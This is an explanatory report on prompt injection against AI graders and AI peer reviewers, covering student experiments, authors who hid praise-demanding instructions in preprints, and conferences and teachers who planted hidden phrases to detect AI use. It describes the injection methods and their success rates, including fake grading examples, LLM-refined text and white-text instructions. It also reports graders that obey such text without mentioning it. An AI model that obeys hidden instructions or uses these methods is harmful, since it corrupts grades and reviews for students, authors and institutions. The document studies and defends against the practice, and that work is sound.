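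The researchers assumed that a student would not know the questions in advance, so they used text that could go into any answer. They wrote some of it themselves, as short orders or false announcements. A second LLM wrote another kind, repeatedly revising its text to get higher scores. The third kind was a long series of made-up grading examples in which poor or even blank answers received full marks. It contained no orders and relied on the grader's tendency to continue a pattern.

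Across all models and attacks, the average success rate was 56.9 percent. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the handwritten text and the text from the second LLM each succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The made-up examples were much more effective, raising the scores it gave in 40 percent of cases even when the grading instructions warned it about manipulation.

Text from the second LLM was less effective overall than the made-up examples and less consistent than the handwritten orders. Li and colleagues attribute this to the second LLM receiving only scores, which did not show why an attempt had failed. Lazare and his mother had better information, because Edgenuity showed them the correct answers as well as their scores.

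### Why the results differ

| | Wanjura and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Three frontier models and one small, older model | Three commercial models, two of them small or fast versions, and two small open models |
| Work graded | 144 whole papers | 3,000 answers, from short replies to essays |
| Inserted text | Orders in a sentence or paragraph | Orders, machine-revised text and made-up grading examples |
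| Measure | Average change in the score | Share of attempts in which the score rose |
| Main result | 2.6 percentage points on frontier models, nearly 20 on GPT-4o mini | 56.9% |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured success. The Michigan State figure counts any rise, however small, while the Wharton figure is the average change. If an inserted sentence raises the scores of 26 papers in every 100 by one point out of 10 and leaves the rest unchanged, the success rate is 26 percent, but the average gain is only 2.6 percentage points. The Wharton result is therefore compatible with a fair number of papers gaining a point.

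The Michigan State experiment also included two methods that worked equally often but raised scores by different amounts. When the grading instructions included a warning, handwritten orders and made-up examples each raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores 56 percent of the time, but the orders raised them by an average of 32 percent of the scale and the examples by 21 percent.

Counting any rise in score as a success can also include rises due to chance. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, had several models grade the same 23 homework assignments five times, with nothing inserted. GPT-5 mini, one of the models in the Michigan State test, gave the same total all five times to only 13 percent of the students. Some scores will therefore rise on a second grading even if the student adds nothing. Li and colleagues graded each answer five times and tested whether the average gains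 were larger than chance would produce. Chance cannot explain their main result, but it may have raised some of the success rates.

The measure does not explain the whole gap, because some of the Michigan State gains were very large. For example, handwritten orders raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 55 percent of the scale despite the warning. This fits the Wharton result for GPT-4o mini and suggests that much of the gap comes from the choice of models. Small models appeal to schools because they cost less, and some can run on a school's own computers.

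Larger models are not reliably safer, though. Manipulation worked on GPT-4.1, a full-sized model, in every Estonian essay. In Yin and colleagues' tests on search results, larger models were usually easier to manipulate.

The type of inserted text probably matters just as much. The Wharton researchers tried only direct demands for full marks, which model developers have had years to train against. Claude models resisted such demands in both experiments. Made-up examples worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the other experiment, but nobody knows whether Claude Opus 4.5 would have resisted them.

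The length of the work is a less certain explanation. A long series of made-up examples can easily outweigh a two-sentence answer, whereas a one-sentence instruction is a tiny part of a research paper. But contrary to this explanation, Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on the longer papers. Those papers also differed from the students' work in authorship and style, so neither experiment isolates the effect of length.

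*GradingAttack* (2026) reports that inserted text assigning the grader a role succeeded 99 percent of the time against one model and 49 percent against another. However, Li and colleagues point out that the paper counted a fall in grading accuracy as a success. Accuracy also falls when the grader gives a mark that is too low, which does not help the student.

### A grader that says nothing

In the Wharton experiment, frontier models' comments mentioned the attempt to influence them in only 1.4 percent of the gradings with inserted text. The models were more likely to mention a single sentence (2.3 percent) than a long paragraph (0.6 percent), perhaps because the paragraph also asked them not to mention it. They almost never mentioned text at the beginning or end of a paper. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models most resistant to such attempts, mentioned inserted text in 0.1 percent of trials.

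If the model resists an attempt at manipulation, the student gets the grade they deserve and the teacher never learns about the attempt, so a normal grade with normal comments is no evidence that a paper is free of manipulation. Successful attempts may be easier to detect. Li and colleagues found that when AI graders raised a score, their written reasons often mentioned following an updated instruction. Teachers can use this only if they read the model's reasons, and many grading systems show only the score.

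Marking several students' answers in one chatbot conversation creates a further risk. An instruction hidden in one answer remains in the text that the chatbot processes as it marks the others, so it could affect other students' grades. *When AI Is Fooled* (2025) tested six popular chatbots on 32 real exam answers from Hong Kong Baptist University, entering the answers both one at a time and all in one conversation.

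Students can also hide instructions to an AI grader in the comments of a programming assignment. Programmers write comments to explain their code to other people, and the computer ignores them when it runs the program. A conventional grader that only runs the code and checks the output is therefore unaffected by them, but an LLM reads them. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) warns that such instructions could win inflated marks even for incorrect programs.

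### A newer test in a real course

AI companies have since replaced all the models in the Wharton and Michigan State experiments. Hajizada and colleagues published the most recent test in November 2026. It used even older models, but their grader had marked four assignments in a real machine learning course with 24 students at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. The grader included several protections against inserted instructions, and instructors reviewed every score before releasing it.

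To test the protections, the researchers wrote one weak answer to each of three homework questions, then made six manipulated versions of each answer. GPT-4.1 gave none of the 18 manipulated answers a higher score than the original. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini resisted on two questions, but on the third every type of manipulation raised the score, by an average of 1 point out of 10. Manipulated answers to one of the other questions lost 0.83 points on average, because some of the inserted text drew the model's attention to weaknesses in the answer.

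GPT-4.1 was also the model that raised the score of every Estonian essay. The contrast suggests that the system around a model can matter as much as the model, but it does not prove this, because the researchers in Qatar did not run the same test without their protections, and programming homework is easier to check against fixed criteria than an essay. Their test was also small, and the students had no part in it.

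None of these experiments attacked the leading models of late 2026. Habibullah and colleagues included newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, but they tested how the teacher's wording changed the grades, not whether a student could manipulate the grades.

### What students have done

The best evidence of students manipulating an LLM grader comes from a course on generative AI at National Taiwan University in spring 2024. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 graded six of the ten assignments for 1,028 students. In an end-of-term survey, 47 percent of the 838 students who agreed to share their answers, or about 390, said they had tried to manipulate the grader into giving them a higher score.

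The attempts often worked. The grader had to output its final score in a fixed format so that a program could find it, and students easily got it to print a high score whatever the quality of their work. Chiang and colleagues found the attempts easy to detect, since the teachers received the grader's response as well as the score.

This figure is weak evidence of how common cheating is in other courses. The course did not forbid manipulation, and it taught students about the technology that graded their work. About 80 percent of the students were studying electrical engineering or computer science. Many of them may have seen manipulating the grader as part of the course.

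They could also raise their scores without inserting anything. Each student had free access to the grader, enough for about 80 attempts on a two-week assignment, and chose which result to submit. LLM scores vary from one run to the next. If an essay usually gets 8 out of 10 but gets 9 one time in ten, a student who submits it ten times has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one 9:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

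The teachers knew about this weakness and accepted it. If they had run the grader themselves, some students would have scored lower than in their own trials and complained, and a small staff could not have handled complaints from a class of 1,000.

Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, gives students an assignment called Hack Your Grade, which she describes in an interview published by OpenAI. Students have to persuade or trick a chatbot into giving them the grade they want, although it has instructions not to give an A. The grade it finally gives them counts. Some students described their hard work or simply persisted, while others used technical forms of prompt injection. The chatbot runs on GPT-4o mini, the model that was easy to influence in the Wharton experiment.

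Neither course shows how often students secretly manipulate a grader against the rules. The Edgenuity students acted without their schools' permission, but press reports describe only a handful of them, and they exploited a keyword counter, not an LLM. There is little evidence that students hide instructions to an LLM in ordinary coursework, and most of the evidence that such instructions can work comes from text that researchers wrote themselves.

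Students can also try to impress an LLM grader by having an LLM write the essay. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the Estonian twelfth-grade exam and then grade them. It gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points, while it gave real students an average of 18.2. The result may partly reflect the preference for machine-written text that Xu and colleagues found in résumé screening, since the same model wrote and graded the essays and no person marked them. Even so, a student with access to a chatbot has little need to hide instructions for the grader in an essay, and some teachers now set traps for AI-written work.

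### Openness and human review

In the Taiwanese survey, more than half of the engineering and computer science students found it unacceptable for a course to use an LLM grader without showing them its instructions or letting them try it. About two-thirds objected if they had to pay to try it, since richer classmates could then get more feedback and improve their work. Around three-quarters accepted the grader if they could try it for free, even if teachers ran it again to determine the final score.

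The same openness helps students who want to manipulate the grader, because they can test one attempt after another. Secrecy would make this harder, but it would not have protected a rule as simple as Edgenuity's, which a parent worked out in a few days. Teachers can limit manipulation while staying open if they publish the criteria and let students practise, but run the grader themselves for the final score. This would stop students from picking the best of 80 results, though not from inserting an instruction that works reliably.

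The remaining safeguard is a teacher who reads the work. In Qatar, grading one assignment for the whole class with GPT-4.1 cost about $2.41, compared with an estimated 10 hours of an instructor's time. Most of the saving would disappear if the instructor then read every answer as carefully as before, so Hajizada and colleagues have the software flag uncertain grades for instructors to review first. This helps with difficult answers, but an inserted instruction that makes the model award full marks could also make it report high confidence. Teachers who can check only some of the work should include a random sample of the confident high grades.

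## Authors who hid instructions to AI reviewers in research papers

In peer review, experts read a paper by others in their field and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. Researchers want favourable reviews because publication, especially in a leading venue, raises their profile and chances of promotion (The Star, *Give a positive review*, 2025).

Reviewers have far more papers to read than they used to. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received over 21,000 submissions in 2025, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, which also cites a Nature survey in which more than half of researchers used AI tools for peer review, often against the rules. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, that AI wrote about 21 percent of the official reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations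 (ICLR) in full. If those reviews fell on papers at random, a paper with four reviewers had a 61 percent chance of getting at least one:

1 − 0.79⁴ = 0.61

An author who expects a machine to review the paper may well be right.

### Seventeen preprints, then eighteen

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported hidden instructions in 17 papers, most of them in computer science, on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The authors had used white or tiny type to hide instructions for AI tools to review the paper favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, the National University of Singapore, and Columbia University and the University of Washington in the United States.

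Ten days later, the journal Nature reported 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nature's count of institutions is much higher than Nikkei Asia's mainly because Nikkei Asia counted only the lead authors' institutions.

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, also found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) sorts the instructions into four types. Ten demanded a positive review, and two of these also told the model not to mention weaknesses. Three told the model to recommend acceptance and supplied the reasons. Two made both demands. The last three outlined a whole review, listing strengths to praise and a few trivial faults to mention. An editor might find such a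 review more believable than pure praise because it contains some criticism.

Many of the texts were identical or nearly so, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from each other. One possible origin is a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested that authors with harsh reviews from LLMs might hide "extra guidance" in their papers.

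Nobody knows how common the practice was. Lin searched for particular phrases, which would miss instructions worded differently, and calls the count a lower bound. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers or in published papers. But an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the preprint. Some authors caught in July 2025 later posted versions without the instructions, though the earlier versions remained public.

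Conferences have better evidence because they hold the files that reviewers received. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) searched its 2025 submissions and found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers, according to its *Publication Ethics*. It did not give an exact number or any figure for rejected papers, so there is still no rate to compare with the 1 percent that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés.

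### Withdrawals, apologies and a defence

A KAIST associate professor who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that inserting the text was "inappropriate" because it encouraged positive reviews even though the conference prohibited AI reviewing. The professor said the authors would withdraw the paper, which they were due to present at ICML. KAIST said it had not known about the hidden text, did not tolerate it, and would use the incident to write guidelines on AI use. Saining Xie's research group at New York University apologised for an instruction in one of its papers. Gibney (2025) reported in Nature's *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* that some of the studies would be removed from preprint servers.

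ICML did not remove anyone. It learned of the problem about a week before the conference, after it had chosen its papers, and thought rejection too severe when authors had probably booked their travel. It contacted the authors and reported them to its oversight committee and board. ICML would apparently have let the KAIST authors keep their place if they had not withdrawn their paper.

A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the hidden text as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences ban reviewers from using AI, and the professor said the hidden text, which normally only a machine would read, was a check on those who ignored the ban.

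The defence that the hidden instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI does not fit their wording, which asked for praise. A trap has to make an AI-written review distinguishable from a person's, and praise does not do this because people write favourable reviews too. An author who receives a favourable review also has little reason to report it. If the instruction works, the reviewer breaks the ban on AI undetected and the author gets a better score.

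The defence is strongest for the eight preprints whose hidden instructions listed specific points to praise, since an author might recognise those points in a review. But the points were general, such as novelty and rigour, and any sympathetic reviewer might make them.

An author who only wanted to catch lazy reviewers had no need to ask for a good review. Lin's example of a genuine trap is an instruction to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested several such texts. One of them, which did not ask for praise, got GPT-4o to put telltale characters in 78 percent of its reviews. Conferences have since set neutral traps too, and ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that most leading models followed the hidden instructions over 80 percent of the time.

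### Is it misconduct?

Lin called the practice "a novel form of research misconduct" in the first version of the commentary, from July 2025. The authors concealed the texts from human readers, and every text favoured its author, which Lin took as evidence of an intention to manipulate. Gitanjali Yadav, a biologist at India's National Institute of Plant Genome Research, also told Nature that the practice should count as misconduct. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the Washington Post, "They're cheating", as quoted in *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* (Wu, 2025).

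The best defense of hidden instructions is that they can cause an unfair acceptance only if a reviewer relies on an LLM, as Collu and colleagues point out. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, had received a review that still contained a chatbot's introductory sentence. When he heard about the hidden instructions, his first reaction was "that's brilliant". He reasoned that reviewers who use AI are not playing fair either, and that a negative review from a chatbot can damage a career.

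ICML rejects this reasoning by comparing hidden instructions to bribes. An author who tries to bribe a reviewer is guilty of misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes. The comparison is a good one because a hidden instruction, like a bribe, helps the author only if the reviewer behaves badly. Hidden instructions also harm people who have broken no rule. If a conference accepts a roughly fixed share of papers, a paper that gets in on an inflated score takes another author's place.

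Poisot's complaint is still fair, because authors have few ways to prove that a reviewer used AI, and a bad review can waste a year of their work. This justifies complaining to the conference, or perhaps hiding a neutral instruction that would reveal AI use, but it does not explain why the remedy should be a higher score.

Lin later softened the label to "questionable research practice", a category for lesser offences, in the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2026. American research agencies reserve "misconduct" for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and Lin no longer wants to assume malice when some authors may have naively copied a text that was going round. Lin still considers the practice a breach of publication ethics whatever the motive, and accepts that institutions may judge it more severely if an author demonstrably deceived an editor and changed the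 outcome. The milder term seems right for a student who copied a joke from social media, but it is harder to apply to someone who hid a detailed outline of the review they wanted.

### Would the instructions have worked?

Several teams have tested hidden instructions on real papers. Collu and colleagues inserted five wordings found in the preprints into two papers that ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review the papers in four ways, ten times each. The hidden text had no measurable effect.

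The hidden instruction had little room to raise the ratings, because in an earlier trial GPT-4o had given the same two papers, unaltered, average ratings of 8.3 and 8 out of 10, although human reviewers had rejected both. Collu and colleagues then wrote two stronger texts, designed to look to the model as if they came from the reviewer. Across 26 rejected papers, the stronger of the two raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.93 to 9.79. On the original two papers, it raised the average rating from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 6.40 to 9.39, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 7.23 to 7.78. An author with some technical knowledge could therefore have manipulated GPT-4o, but the authors caught in July 2025 probably did not.

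Other models responded to the wording used in real papers. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) copied one instruction of each of Lin's four types, word for word, into 100 randomly chosen ICLR 2025 submissions. The table shows the average ratings out of 10 from three commercial models. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

| Hidden text | Preprints that used this type | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
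|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Demand for a positive review | 10 | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 |
| Demand for acceptance | 3 | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 |
| Both demands | 2 | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 |
| Outline of the review | 3 | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 |

The most common type of instruction was the least effective, or nearly so, on all three models. Combining both demands worked best on Gemini and DeepSeek, but only two of the 18 preprints did this. Weighted by how many preprints used each type, the average expected gain was about 0.3 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 from GPT-5 and 1.1 from DeepSeek-V3. The estimate is rough because Zhou and colleagues tested only the plainest version of the demand for a positive review on all 100 papers, and a version that also ruled out criticism did better in a smaller test.

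Even a large gain in one review has a limited effect on a paper with several reviewers. If one of four reviewers used DeepSeek and that reviewer's rating rose by 2.8 points, the largest gain in the table, the paper's average would rise by 0.7. That could decide a borderline case, but it would not get a paper accepted if the other three reviewers disliked it.

Zhou and colleagues also had an LLM revise the hidden text up to three times based on the AI reviewer's comments. This brought the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek close to 10, while GPT-5's stayed at about 7. Authors can't see a conference's reviews while preparing a paper, but they can ask a public chatbot for a practice review and use it to revise the hidden text. Zhou and colleagues found that text refined against one model could also work on another.

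A simple sentence can also be very effective. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. He either added nothing before a paper, added a remark that it was very good and deserved high scores, or added a remark that it was very bad and deserved low ones. GPT-5 mini rated 54 percent of the papers as borderline acceptable or better without a remark, and 100 percent with the favourable one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 94 to 100 percent.

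The unfavourable remark cut Gemini's approval rate to zero, so the model was not resistant to inserted instructions. The favourable remark raised the rate only slightly because Gemini was already approving nearly everything. Three other models hardly reacted to either remark. However, all three often gave scores that did not exist on the review form, and Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions poorly may also be poor at following inserted ones.

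Hidden instructions can affect a review only if the text reaches the model and the reviewer leaves the verdict to the model. Keuper found that ChatGPT read white text in a PDF but Google's Gemini website did not, apparently because the site worked from an image of the page. But Collu and colleagues did get hidden text through to a Gemini model. In a small test by Lin, hidden demands for praise made no difference when the reviewer had explicitly asked for criticism.

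### Generous reviewers are the easiest to sway

The experiments mostly found that LLM reviewers were too generous, although Lorraine's post was addressed to authors who had received harsh reviews from LLMs. Human reviewers gave favourable ratings in 43 percent of the reviews in Keuper's sample. Five of the ten models did so for at least 89 percent of the papers, even though Keuper had told them that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were 1.91 points higher than human reviewers' without hidden text, and the most effective hidden text raised them by another 1.91. Keuper concludes that authors don't need to break the rules to counter AI reviewers, because those reviewers will mostly be positive anyway.

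*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that, across 1,441 papers, inserting a demand for praise raised the average AI rating by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21.

Some newer models are stricter. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, from May 2026, tested 12 models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. The researchers hid a demand for a positive review behind text that looked like a harmless notice to human readers. They looked at papers that a model had originally rated below 8, the score for "accept" on ICLR's scale. The table shows the results for five of the models on the ICLR 2025 papers, about three-quarters of which the conference had accepted.

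| Model | Papers rated 8 or higher with nothing hidden | Lower-rated papers that hidden text raised to 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0% | 0.4% |

In this test, the stricter a model was, the less an author could generally gain by manipulating it, even though a harsh review gives an author more reason to try. With Gemini 3 Flash, hidden text would have increased the share of papers rated 8 or higher from about 87 to 95 percent, assuming it lowered no ratings. With GPT-5.4, which on average rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did, the share would have stayed close to 4 percent. Manipulating Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, was almost pointless because it already gave 97 percent of the ICLR 2025 papers at least an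 8.

Results also varied between conferences. Hidden text raised GPT-4o-mini's ratings for 96 percent of the lower-rated NeurIPS 2022 papers, but for only 26 percent of those from ICLR 2025. One team's success rate for a model may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would treat other papers.

Hidden text might also soften a review without changing its score. With hidden text added, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its rating of only about a tenth of the lower-rated papers, but it made fewer negative points about 39 percent of them. This is weak evidence, because some second reviews would have contained fewer criticisms anyway, and the study did not check how often that happens by comparing two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

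These tests do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would respond, because OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. A resistant model also gives a conference little protection if reviewers can choose their own, since they may use GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, or an old free model.

### What the rules say in late 2026

In July 2025, ICML called hiding instructions to AI reviewers scientific misconduct, but it let the papers that contained them stand. Its much harsher rules for 2026, in *Peer-review Ethics*, forbid any attempt at prompt injection and allow the conference to reject all of an author's submissions without review, even if some of the offending paper's authors didn't know about the hidden text. ICML also keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules and may share their names with other conferences and journals that ask.

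Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the conference may reject every submission by any author of a paper containing hidden instructions. If a paper has five authors and each has three other submissions with no overlap, one hidden line could lead to the rejection of 16 papers. The chairs mainly warn heads of research groups, who put their names to many papers and may not check each file.

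The penalty gives senior researchers, who are well placed to check their students' submissions, a strong reason to do so. It also punishes people who had no part in the deception, including co-authors on unrelated papers who have never met the person responsible. The penalty is optional, so the conference can spare them, but the rules do not specify when it will.

ICML's 2026 definition covers text inserted "with the intention to manipulate LLMs" and mentions favourable reviews only as an example. In 2025, ICML had expressly allowed hidden text meant to detect AI reviewing. An author who hides such text today could violate the new wording, even if the text is neutral about the paper, because it also works by manipulating the model.

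ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. ICML took the same position in 2025.

Publishers have concentrated on reviewers instead. When Lin checked in July 2025, Elsevier prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46 percent banned it, 32 percent allowed it with conditions and 22 percent gave no guidance. These rules cover reviewers' use of AI but not how editors should handle authors who hide instructions in their papers. In the 2026 version, Lin was still calling on journals, publishers and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises them, to adopt explicit rules and penalties for both authors and reviewers.

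Conferences have begun to use AI reviewers openly. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper an AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review contained no score, which removed the most obvious target for manipulation, but its criticisms could still influence the people who decided whether to accept the paper. ICML let its 2026 reviewers use LLMs fairly broadly if the authors consented. Where AI use is allowed, authors cannot credibly defend a hidden demand for praise as a trap for reviewers who break the rules.

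*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a purpose-built review system that studies a paper in several passes before it writes a review. The system was good at finding errors that the researchers had planted in published papers, but in October 2026 they confirmed through tests that AI review systems remain vulnerable to manipulation by authors.

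## Conferences and teachers who hide instructions to catch AI use

Like authors, conference organisers and teachers hide instructions in documents, but they do it to find out who has handed their work over to an LLM. An organiser uses hidden text in a paper to tell any LLM that processes the file to include a certain phrase in its answer. If a reviewer uploads the file to a chatbot and pastes the answer into the review form, the review will contain the phrase, and the organiser can search for it.

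Hidden instructions in a paper don't catch reviewers who write their own reviews and have a chatbot correct the grammar, because the chatbot never receives the paper. Software that judges a text by its style is more likely to misclassify such reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified reviews as machine-written when people had written them and an LLM had only polished them. NeurIPS (2026) nevertheless relied on a style detector for its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. It decided to reject 178 of them, or 18.4 percent, and to ask for evidence that people had done substantial work on another 123.

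### Why the phrase has to be random

A reviewer might write the planted phrase by coincidence. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, showed how to calculate that risk. The organiser draws the phrase at random from a long list, separately for each review. Suppose the list has *N* phrases and an honest review happens to contain *m* of them. Since the draw had nothing to do with the review, the chance that it picked one of those *m* phrases is

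m / N

This calculation doesn't depend on how people write. If the organiser used one fixed phrase instead, a reviewer who often used that phrase could be accused of using AI in every review they wrote.

Rao and colleagues compared three kinds of planted text. They also searched 10,022 ICLR 2021 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed, for every item on the list for each kind. An organiser can use their counts to estimate how many honest reviewers would be accused if any match were treated as proof.

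| Planted text | Items on the list | Expected false accusations in 10,022 reviews | Still present after another LLM paraphrased the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set opening phrase | 1,200 | 0.1 | 0% |
| A rare technical term | 1,000 | 46 | 81–95% |
| An invented citation | 109,989 | 0.003 | 94–100% |

Technical terms did badly because the average honest review already contained between four and five of them. The invented citation was safest because the list was long and honest reviews rarely contained anything on it. When the researchers hid the request in white text, the citation appeared in 98.6 percent of the reviews that LLMs wrote. When they asked GPT-4o whether papers contained hidden text like this, it detected the citation request in only 19 percent of them. It sometimes followed a planted request even after detecting it.

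### The reviewer check at ICML 2026

ICML assigned each of its 2026 reviewers one of two policies. The conservative policy banned LLMs, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that reviewers who broke their assigned policy could have their own submissions rejected.

For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to use both. The second phrase makes a great difference. Suppose every honest review contained eight phrases from the list. With one planted phrase, the expected number of false accusations among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy would be

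53,000 × 8/170,000 ≈ 2.5

With two, it would be

53,000 × (8/170,000) × (7/169,999) ≈ 0.0001

ICML puts the chance of wrongly flagging even one of these reviews at the same figure, 1 in 10,000.

The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. A person looked at each one to make sure the reviewer had not simply noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. These papers belonged to 398 of the flagged reviewers, who were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. The other 108 people had no papers submitted under this arrangement.

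ICML admits that the trap was easy to avoid and may have caught only the most careless offenders. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, which excluded reviewers ICML had already caught, 22.5 percent of those who said they were under the conservative policy admitted using an LLM. About 63 percent of the 17,886 reviewers worked under that policy. If the respondents were typical, about 2,400 people broke the ban undetected, and the trap caught only about one offender in six. Many of the others probably used an LLM in ways the trap could not detect, such as polishing their own sentences. The check had very high precision but low recall.

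### What NeurIPS inserted

NeurIPS hid similar instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers for its December 2026 conference. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to outside chatbots because doing so breaches confidentiality. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the planted phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". NeurIPS appears not to have published how many reviews it caught. Its organising committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the details "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention".

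Many reviewers could write such phrases without an LLM. Ordinary wording keeps a careless reviewer from noticing the trap, but it also makes a coincidence more likely, so a match is weak evidence of LLM use unless NeurIPS drew the phrases at random and required more than one. It may have done so, because Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method with Rao and ran the check at ICML, shared ICML's approach with the NeurIPS team. But Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If the phrases were also the same, the calculation behind ICML's low error rate does not apply. NeurIPS could settle this by publishing its method now that the reviews are in.

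The trap also nearly harmed an author. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Microsoft Word before reviewing them, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the first paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the trap on Reddit. His suspicion was reasonable, since NeurIPS (2026) strictly prohibits authors from attempting prompt injection. The committee says it has told every reviewer who reported the text not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help an author whose reviewer lowered the score without reporting the text.

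### A midterm about Madagascar

In July 2026, Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, posted a TikTok video about a simpler trap. AfroTech reports that his midterm asked students to compare the Industrial Revolution with today's digital age, and that he added the word "Madagascar" to the question in white letters. Students who pasted the question into a chatbot got an essay that mentioned Madagascar, and many handed it in without checking. Of the 35 students in two summer classes, 32 failed part of the exam.

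Gibson chose one word for everybody, so there is no random draw from which to calculate an error rate. Coincidence cannot explain 32 matches out of 35, especially as he found many of the references bizarre. It could still explain a single match. If one honest student in 100 would mention Madagascar in such an essay, the chance of at least one innocent mention among 35 students is

1 − 0.99³⁵ ≈ 30%

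A teacher who uses this trap should therefore check how the student used the word, and could reduce the risk by giving each student a different random word.

Gibson showed the students the hidden text and invited appeals. He changed one student's score after she explained that her device was in dark mode. According to AfroTech, this setting kept the hidden word from appearing on her screen. That is puzzling, since nobody was supposed to see the word anyway. Dark mode often does the opposite, making white letters readable against a dark background. A student who saw the word could easily have taken it for part of the question. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* nevertheless presents all 32 students as cheats.

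### Innocent matches that are not coincidences

Random phrases protect people from coincidental matches, but not someone who comes across the hidden instruction and follows it in good faith. Screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind people, may read white letters just like black ones. A blind student who heard "Madagascar" in an exam question would have good reason to write about it. The same could happen to a student who pasted the question into a plain-text file to make notes. Reviewers are less likely to obey a strange order to use a certain phrase, but they may well blame the authors for it, as Auer did.

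Permitted use of AI can also produce a match. ICML's check flagged nearly 1,000 of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, or about 2.9 percent. ICML took no action over them because these reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM. Some had probably broken the rules by letting it write the review, but others may only have had it polish their text with the paper still in the same conversation, and the planted phrases cannot be used to tell which happened.

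A match is therefore evidence of a violation only when the rules forbid giving the file to an LLM at all and the reviewer knows this. In the survey, two months after the reviews, 9.7 percent of ICML reviewers were unsure which policy had applied to them, though some may have preferred not to say. ICML had displayed the policy beside every paper, so few can have had a good reason for not knowing it while they were reviewing.

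NeurIPS's rules were harder to enforce because volunteers in an experiment (NeurIPS, 2026) could use an LLM built into the reviewing website for some papers but had to review others without AI. If that LLM received a file with the hidden instruction, a legitimate review could contain the telltale phrases. Before accusing anyone, the organisers would have to check whether the reviewer was allowed to use AI on that paper.

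### Whether institutions may use concealment

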